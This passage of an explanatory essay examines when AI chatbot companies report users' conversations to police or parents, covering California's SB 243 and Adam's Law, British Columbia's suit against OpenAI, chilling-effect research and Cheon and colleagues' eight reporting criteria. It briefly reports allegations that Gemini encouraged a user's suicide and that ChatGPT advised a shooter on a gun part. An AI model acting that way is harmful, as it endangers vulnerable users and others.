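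The comparison with therapists works best for cases like Tumbler Ridge, where trained staff read the conversations and discussed calling the police. It is weaker when software has flagged a chat that nobody has read. *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, may test the second situation. A father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself so that he and the chatbot could "be together". According to the complaint, the system flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. Lior thinks so many flags could support a duty to act. The flags would be much stronger evidence if a person at Google had seen them.

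### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

A duty to warn can also do harm if it makes potentially violent people less likely to seek help. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this by comparing homicide rates across American states as they adopted different laws at different times. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), he estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by 5%.

Edwards attributes the increase to some patients avoiding treatment, or to therapy working less well when patients can't speak freely. But he measured homicides, not what patients told their therapists. People in therapy presumably commit only a small share of all homicides, so a 5% increase in the total looks surprisingly large. States that adopted these laws may also have differed in ways his analysis didn't capture.

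The result may not carry over to chatbots either, because someone who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose much less than someone who avoids professional treatment, or may talk to a friend instead. Edwards' study is still a good reason not to assume that a law requiring more warnings would save lives.

### California's SB 243

Recent chatbot laws mostly require companies to help users rather than report them to the police. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Customer service chatbots are exempt.

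A company may not offer such a chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details on its website, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Much of this resembles what ChatGPT was already doing in 2023. SB 243's crisis protocol does not require the company to tell a parent, a friend or the police.

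From 1 July 2027, companies will also have to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. These figures will not show how many of the referred users got help.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law in honour of Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Most of its rules for users under 18 take effect on 1 July 2027. They replace SB 243's separate requirements for known minors, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

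If a company determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of these things:

- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if their accounts are linked and the notice doesn't risk serious harm to the child
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or another crisis line

*A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote SB 1119, says the bill requires companies to notify parents. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets a company offer a crisis line instead. A missed alert like those in Common Sense Media's tests would therefore not necessarily break the law. An earlier version appears to have given companies 12 hours to notify a linked parent, according to a June analysis from the California Legislature.

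The law handles dangerous parents better than OpenAI's published policy does. A company that knows a father is violent can use the crisis line instead of alerting him. Companies must also tell linked teenagers in advance that a parent may receive a notice, and again when they send one, which would give a teenager at least some warning before a parent came into the room.

However, another section applies once a company knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. The company must then notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already done so. This section doesn't require a linked account or repeat the exception for notices that could put the child in danger. A girl who survived a suicide attempt might therefore lose the protection of that exception, unless courts decide that a notice isn't "practicable" if it would endanger her.

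The company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Parents can still request a child's personal information to the extent that California privacy law allows, so some parents might eventually obtain much more than the short alert contained.

#### Age checks and daily limits

Adam's Law also lets companies choose how to handle age. A company can determine a user's age under California's age assurance rules, which rely on age information from a device's operating system or an app store, or it can apply the protections for children to everyone. The first option could be less intrusive than OpenAI's age prediction, because the company wouldn't need to infer a user's age from what they talk about. But it depends on the device having the user's correct age, which a shared family tablet may not have.

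This age rule should apply from the start of 2027, because California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted. The July 2027 start date does not apply to it.

By default, a child may spend no more than one hour in a single session and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, and only if the parent's and child's accounts are linked. This rule gives teenagers a reason to link accounts, which would make alerts possible for more families, but also a reason to pretend to be adults.

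Companies face civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the Adam's Law bill unless lawmakers changed it, calling its obligations too prescriptive and burdensome, according to a July analysis from the California State Assembly. The bill lets companies choose between an alert and a crisis line, which leaves them considerable freedom in the most serious cases. It also does not require them to report threats against other people to the police.

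### Proposals for mandatory reporting

State legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). One California proposal, the PAUSE Act, would require companies to have a system for responding to "credible crisis expressions", including statements of intent to harm others. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as a set of duties for chatbot operators, the first of which covers what the chatbot must show the user.

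Canada's debate has focused more on alerting police. After Tumbler Ridge, the justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes. The B.C. government (2026) asked for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns and credible risks. In September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable for crimes arising from their technology. Parliament would have to turn these requests into law before they bound any company.

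In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist opposes lowering the threshold for reporting users to police. He distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot writes and requiring a company to monitor what its users write. If companies had to monitor users, similar reporting rules could spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would instead make companies publish their criteria for escalating cases and the number of disclosures they make to police each year. If those criteria proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

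Geist accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, but he argues that OpenAI "should be judged based on its processes and whether it properly adhered to them". That standard would protect a company from being judged in hindsight only if its process was reasonable to begin with.

A New York University proposal, summarised in SSRC's *Between 988 and 911*, takes a similar approach. Companies would have to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violence. Staff would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the police, but companies would have no general duty to monitor users. Requiring threats to be specific would make this standard narrower than OpenAI's current criteria.

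### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia and the Tumbler Ridge school district sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and making a defective product. They want compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and court orders to prevent another attack. They claim in the complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

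To win its negligence claim, the province must at least persuade the court that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, and that a report would probably have prevented the attack. *Tarasoff* helps establish the duty but doesn't help much to show that a report would have worked, because Poddar's doctors did call the police, who spoke to him and let him go. The Canadian police already knew about Van Rootselaar, so a call might not have changed much.

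The aiding and abetting claim looks even harder to win, because failing to report a crime is different from helping someone commit it. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be ChatGPT's replies, if reports that it advised her on a gun part are accurate.

Before the province filed its suit, Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026) that its legal theory was new and faced real obstacles. By early September, no court had tested the Tumbler Ridge claims against OpenAI. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that witnesses filed 30 suits that month after mediation failed, and that David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, accused OpenAI of abandoning the mediation. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would "continue to engage in good faith".

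Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. The eight states' suits focus on the company's safety claims. This avoids some of British Columbia's difficulties, because a state can challenge misleading statements without proving that OpenAI had a duty to call the police about a particular user.

### Why lawsuits favour reporting

Users are much less likely to win damages for a mistaken report. The Stored Communications Act lets people sue over knowing or intentional violations, but a company has a complete defence if it relied in good faith on one of the Act's exceptions. Even a user who found out about the report would have to show that the company's staff didn't honestly believe there was an emergency.

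An example with invented figures shows how this could affect a company's decisions. Suppose that staying silent about a user who later attacks someone would cost the company $50 million in lawsuits, while reporting a harmless user would cost it $1,000 on average. If the company considered only these costs, it would report any user with more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of carrying out an attack.

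Suppose the wrongly reported person suffers harm worth $100,000, perhaps because he loses his job after armed police arrive at his home. If the company had to pay for that harm too, it would report only people with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of attacking someone. When a user's risk falls between those two thresholds, the company saves money by reporting him, while users bear the harm from wrong reports.

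A report to police can help the company even if it doesn't stop the attack. If police visited the man and found nothing, victims could still sue over the chatbot's answers, but they could no longer accuse the company of staying silent.

Companies also have reasons to report less. Privacy-conscious users may leave, reviewers cost money, and a company that stops looking for threats could claim that it never knew about them. OpenAI also had little experience of such lawsuits when it decided not to report Van Rootselaar. But after Tumbler Ridge, a company's lawyers can easily imagine the consequences of missing an attacker, and they have few comparable cases about harmless users who were reported.

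Copying the therapists' rule could make this imbalance worse, because a company that could avoid liability just by notifying the police would have even more reason to report doubtful cases. Protecting companies that follow reasonable, published criteria would be better, because it would also cover careful decisions not to report. Users who are wrongly reported would still need a way to find out what happened and seek compensation. Otherwise, companies could keep ignoring much of the harm to those users.

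## Confidentiality and the conditions for breaking it

A wrong report mostly harms the person reported, but escalation also harms users who are never flagged, because they lose an outlet where nothing they say will be reported. A man who types that he could kill his brother may only want to express the thought. If he knows that a stranger might read the message and report it, he has to think first about how it will look.

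He also can't predict who will read it. A patient can ask a therapist what she would have to report, but OpenAI has not published enough for the man to work out whether only software will process his message or whether it will also reach a reviewer, a contact he chose last year or the police.

Many users already doubt that their chats are private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), they gave an average rating of 40 when asked whether such chats would stay private. About 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 27% used ChatGPT for mental health support.

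### When a company has read the threat

If a hotel cleaner found a guest's written plan to shoot his wife, most people would expect her to call the police, even though she has no professional duty to the wife and the guest never meant her to see the plan. A reviewer at OpenAI who reads a credible threat is in much the same position. Staying silent would protect the user's confidentiality but risk the life of someone who doesn't know she needs to protect herself. That is worse than risking a needless police visit, for which the company can apologise, because a killing can't be undone.

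This argument is strongest once a reviewer has found the threat credible. It does less to justify the search that found the threat, because the cleaner came across the plan while making the bed, whereas OpenAI runs software over people's conversations to look for such plans.

Geist relies on that difference when he objects that reporting duties would lead companies to watch everyone more closely. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to learn what their safety policies were, so Geist wants companies to publish their standards before anyone lowers the threshold for calling the police.

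That order makes sense, because outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI's old threshold was wrong or its staff misapplied it. But a published standard can be a bad one, and publishing it doesn't protect a victim whose attacker falls just short of it. A government or a company eventually has to decide where the threshold should be.

Altman's comparison with doctors and lawyers suggests another reason for restraint, since people get better help from a doctor when they can speak freely, and the same may be true of a chatbot. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was developing security features to keep data private "even from OpenAI employees", with exceptions for the most serious risks.

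The comparison with doctors supports a narrower practice than OpenAI's. Doctors break confidentiality when someone is in danger, but they act on what a patient tells them and don't screen millions of conversations for suspects. American health providers must also give patients a notice of their privacy practices. If chats had the same protection, users would learn the exceptions before confiding anything, and OpenAI would have a legal duty to keep the rest secret, whereas users now mostly have to rely on its promises.

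### Whether people will confide less

A chilling effect occurs when people say or look up less because they believe someone is watching. It could make escalation self-defeating by leading users to hide dangerous thoughts from chatbots, as some patients already hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. But the best measurements of the effect online concern government surveillance.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He collected the monthly views of 48 such articles from January 2012 to August 2014.

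Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards. The decline could have begun before the leaks, so Penney also estimated the sudden change in June 2013 and the trends before and after it. He excluded the article on Hamas from this analysis because views of it had soared during two conflicts in Gaza.

| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
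|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Changed from rising to falling |
| The 30 of these most likely to raise privacy concerns | 25% | Changed from rising to falling |
| Articles on domestic security agencies | 7%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Kept rising |

If the terrorism articles would have lost 15% of their views anyway, the leaks explain only about 10 percentage points of the drop. The lasting decline is even less certain, because the trend did not change significantly when Penney included the Hamas article. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have made interest in terrorism unusually high just before the leaks.

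Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid the subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is below the midpoint, so the typical rater did not expect to avoid them.

In 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared the popularity of 282 Google search terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks, according to the abstract on The Living Library. People searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney puts the drop at 5%, and Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* notes that it lasted only a few months. StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the finding interesting but dismissed a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as "a wild exaggeration".

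These studies are only indirect evidence about chatbots, because they measured how often people looked up facts, not how much they confided. Someone who skips an article about dirty bombs loses very little, while someone who stops writing to a chatbot about suicide may have no other outlet that night. The Snowden leaks were in the news for months, whereas many ChatGPT users have probably never heard of OpenAI's referral policy. The effect on chatbot users could therefore be weaker or stronger than the effect in these studies.

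Americans in the search study did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", although people in other countries did, according to Priceonomics. This is one reason to expect a weaker effect on personal subjects, but Americans had little reason to think that the NSA cared about those searches. A suicidal user has much more reason to fear a visit from the police.

### What chatbot users say about sharing

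Tran and colleagues address the question more directly because they surveyed chatbot users. Each of the 300 participants read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, why, and whether the user had consented. Participants then rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

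The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 out of 100. It was about 4 points lower when nobody had told the user about the data collection than when the company had asked for consent in advance. Leaving in personal details lowered it by another 2 points. It made no detectable difference whether the chats went to a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was advertising or fighting terrorism.

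A police referral has the features that participants disliked, because it has to identify the user, who usually hasn't agreed to it. But none of the scenarios described a danger to someone's life, so the survey can't show whether people would object to sharing a chat to stop a murder.

It also can't show whether people confide less. Participants discussed their health and money with ChatGPT even though they doubted that their chats were private, which suggests that a general worry about privacy doesn't stop most users. But the survey included only ChatGPT users, so it would have missed anyone whom the worry had already driven away. A vague doubt about privacy may also affect people less than knowing that a company has sent police to someone's door.

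Researchers could test this more directly by telling half of a group of volunteers that staff may report dangerous messages to the police, and then comparing what the two halves tell a chatbot about the same kind of problem. Cheon and colleagues list the effect of referral policies on people seeking help as a question for future research. It is plausible that users will confide less, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

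### Judging information by the setting it came from

Even if users confided just as much, they could still object to where their words end up. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains why. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where it began. A patient who tells her doctor about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary. If the doctor told her employer, he would break the norms of medicine, even if many other people already knew.

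The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, its type and the conditions on passing it along, such as consent or secrecy. Changing any one of these creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. The theory is hard to apply to chatbots because the setting is too new to have settled norms.

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues at two South Korean universities published a detailed attempt to supply those norms. They borrow from three older settings: confidential counselling, private messages and online posts. Their study covers police referrals, but not alerts to parents or trusted contacts. They divide a report into five stages.

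| Stage | Who or what receives the conversation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The chatbot | To answer the user |
| Detection | Automated software | To find risks or broken rules |
| Review | Company staff | To decide whether to report |
| Referral | Police | To prevent harm |
| Subsequent use | Prosecutors and courts | To punish |

Each step may look small compared with the one before it, so the researchers compare every stage with the original conversation and require a separate justification for each. Even if a company would be right to tell the police about the South Korean man who threatened Anthropic, a prosecutor could still be wrong to charge him.

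Cheon and colleagues start from the premise that a company may use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards. They acknowledge that their premise is a normative choice, not a finding from asking users. They defend it by arguing that people confide private things to chatbots and that companies have far more information and power than users do. Someone who started from the potential victim's interests might instead ask companies to justify staying silent.

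### The eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues set out eight criteria for a justified report, some required, some presumptive and some recommended. A company must always meet the required criteria. It may depart from a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. Meeting a recommended criterion protects users better, but a report can be justified without it.

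| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Harm that is about to happen | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | A person, place or group that is apparently at risk | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgement | Facts from the conversation, human review, and published factors that decide a report | Required |
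| 5. Suitable recipient | Police for risks to others, but not for self-harm | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | Disclosure of the types of data sent, and no more data than necessary | Required |
| 7. Control over later use | Separate limits on punishing the user for the conversation itself | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Published criteria and procedures, and a message to the user once the danger has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

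The researchers based the strength of each criterion on what HIPAA, the emergency disclosure exception and California's rules for therapists have in common. They made serious harm a required criterion because it is a condition in all three, and an identifiable target only a presumptive one because it is a condition only in California's rules.

Cheon and colleagues don't always follow this method. All three sets of rules require imminence in some form, but the researchers normally require it and allow exceptions, because a strict rule would miss someone who has bought a gun for an attack but not chosen a day. They also require human review and publication of the factors that decide a case, which none of the three sets of rules does. These choices are defensible, but they rest more on the researchers' own judgement than on existing law.

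### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues then checked the six companies' 27 documents against the criteria. They left out the seventh criterion, which only the state can meet, and split the eighth into notice before and notice after. That gave eight judgements for each company and 48 in all.

Three of the study's four authors made each judgement independently. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, or 85%, and the majority decided the rest, which split two to one. They all agreed on every company's policy on imminence, but on only three companies' policies on minimal information. The high agreement shows they applied their guidelines consistently, but people using other guidelines might have reached different results.

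| Company | Dangers that may lead to disclosure | Who decides | What it may hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk to others, according to its safety notice | Trained staff | Personal data, including how someone uses its services |
| Microsoft | Death or serious injury, but also crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | Not stated | "Limited information", which may include content |
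| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud and threats to property | Not stated | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Not stated | Inputs, outputs and actions, among other things |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | What the user and the chatbot wrote |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | "Personal information" |

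OpenAI does best in this comparison. It is the only company that says people decide whether to report a user and describes the steps from detection to referral. But its lead on which dangers justify a report holds only if readers rely on its safety notice rather than its privacy policy. Unlike the notice, the privacy policy, which OpenAI updated in September, lets the company share data with governments to protect its property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms.

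Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice because it specifically covers reports to police. The three evaluators had first read the policies the other way, and on that reading no company limits its reports to dangers to life or safety. OpenAI could settle this by adding one sentence to its privacy policy saying that the safety notice governs such reports.

No company names the facts that would lead to a report or requires an identifiable target. Companies could give more detail, as Meta does when it tells parents that its software looks for teenagers' clear references to hurting themselves and that staff will review every flagged chat before sending an alert.

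None of the six companies promises to tell users that it has reported them, though five promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta say that if an emergency delays this notice, they will send it afterward. A user might therefore be told that the police requested his chats but never find out that a company had volunteered them.

The documents may not match what companies do. Human reviewers at Anthropic looked at the Lee County woman's messages before the company reported her, although its policies don't commit it to human review. How precisely a policy is written doesn't necessarily show how carefully the company handles cases.

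### Applying the criteria to an invented conversation

Suppose a father who has lost custody of his daughter writes to a chatbot over ten days. He says that the people at the family court "won't be doing this to anyone else". He mentions that he has bought a pistol and has twice sat across the street from the court to see which door the staff use. He gives no date and never says he will shoot anyone. In between, he writes about his drinking and asks for help with an email to his daughter.

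**Severity, imminence and target.** If this is a threat, it is a threat to kill, so the case meets the severity criterion. It also meets the target criterion, because the court staff are an identifiable group. But nothing suggests that an attack is imminent, so the company can report him only under the exception for concrete preparations.

The user's pistol and visits to the staff door could be preparations for an attack, but a reviewer still has to confirm that he intends one and could realistically carry it out. Suppose she reads his earlier messages and finds that he had asked the chatbot to help him write a complaint against the judge. "Won't be doing this to anyone else" might then refer to the complaint, and he might have bought the pistol after a burglary. If she can't confirm his intent, she must not report him under the criteria, and the company can only warn him, restrict his account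 or suggest counselling.

Many people would find that alarming, given the gun and the door. If he sent one more message saying the pistol was "for them", the exception would probably apply, provided the company had published it. The reviewer is still uncertain after applying the criteria, but she knows which fact she is missing.

Suppose he does send that message. The reviewer now has facts from the conversation, and a person has made the decision. But the fourth criterion also requires the company to have published the factors that decide a report, and no company has done so. Taken literally, the criteria would make every current police referral unjustified, including the one that led deputies to the frightened woman in Florida. That seems too strict. A company that keeps those factors secret wrongs its users in general, but it can still be right to report a man who is about to kill someone.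 The publication requirement works better as a test of a company's policy than of a single report.

The company would give the police the messages about the court, the pistol and the door, along with his name and whatever they needed to find him. It would not give them the email to his daughter. It would direct him to crisis support for any risk of harming himself.

If officers found that the user posed no danger, a prosecutor would need a court's approval before charging him over the messages alone. Once the danger had passed, the company would tell him that it had reported him.

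### Publishing the criteria

Geist wants companies to publish their criteria for breaking confidentiality, as do Cheon and colleagues. Users would then know what they risk by writing something, and outsiders could judge whether a company had followed its own rules. But someone planning an attack could read the criteria too, and might leave out the target and date or claim the plan was for a novel.

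Cheon and colleagues would have companies publish which facts matter but keep the detection method secret. This answers much of the objection, because anyone could guess that a named victim and a newly bought gun are warning signs. An exact rule, such as reporting anyone who mentions a weapon and a place within a week, would be easier to evade. Companies also want some discretion for dangers they haven't foreseen. They could keep it by publishing exceptions as well as rules, so long as the exceptions aren't so broad that the rules no longer constrain them.

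### Sending the police less

Cheon and colleagues propose that the company send only what the police need to prevent the harm, and that officers use legal process to get the rest. That would keep the father's email to his daughter out of a police file. But it could also mislead the officers, because an excerpt that mentioned the pistol and omitted the complaint to the judge would make him look more dangerous than the full conversation does.

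Officers might also need to know private details, such as his heavy drinking or talk of dying, for their own safety and his. A better rule for a "minimal" report would include the chatbot's replies and anything suggesting he is less likely to carry out the threat, even if that made the report longer, and leave out private matters that have no bearing on the danger. Reviewers would need more time to prepare such a report. If an emergency didn't allow it, they could send the threat and the user's location first and the context soon afterwards.

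### Telling users afterwards

A user who doesn't know that a company reported him can't correct a mistake, complain or sue. Telling him later would fix that and give companies a reason to be careful. But it could also enrage a violent man or lead him to blame the person he had threatened. The company may not know when the danger is over, because the police don't have to tell it what they found.

Cheon and colleagues would let the company delay or omit the notice if sending it would increase the risk or obstruct an investigation, as long as the company records why. A company could use this exception to delay indefinitely, and a fixed deadline that only a court could extend would make that harder. HIPAA has a milder rule, which lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures. A similar rule for chatbot companies would spare them from contacting dangerous people, but it would help only users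 who already suspected a disclosure.

### Court review before prosecution

The last proposal would keep a report made to prevent harm from automatically becoming a criminal case. Cheon and colleagues take the idea from a federal law that bars the use of addiction treatment records against a patient in criminal proceedings unless the patient consents or a court orders it. Before a prosecutor could punish someone for a reported conversation, a judge would ask whether the report had met the criteria and whether the person had done anything beyond writing.

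A critic could fairly ask why a threat typed to a chatbot should get more protection than the same words in an email. One answer is that the email reaches someone it can frighten. Another is that people may confide in a chatbot to calm down, much as patients enter treatment to recover, and fear of prosecution could discourage them from doing either. The second answer is weaker because people also use chatbots to write code and plan holidays. Cheon and colleagues accept that the comparison with treatment is imperfect.

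The review would not cover a conversation that prosecutors use as evidence of another crime. In the Florida case, prosecutors could still have used the ChatGPT messages to help prove stalking. This exception is sensible, but it could exclude many of the conversations the review is meant to cover. If the police had arrested the father outside the court with his pistol, a prosecutor might have charged him with attempted murder and used the chats to prove his intent. He would then have faced punishment largely because of what he had typed, and no judge would have reviewed the report first.
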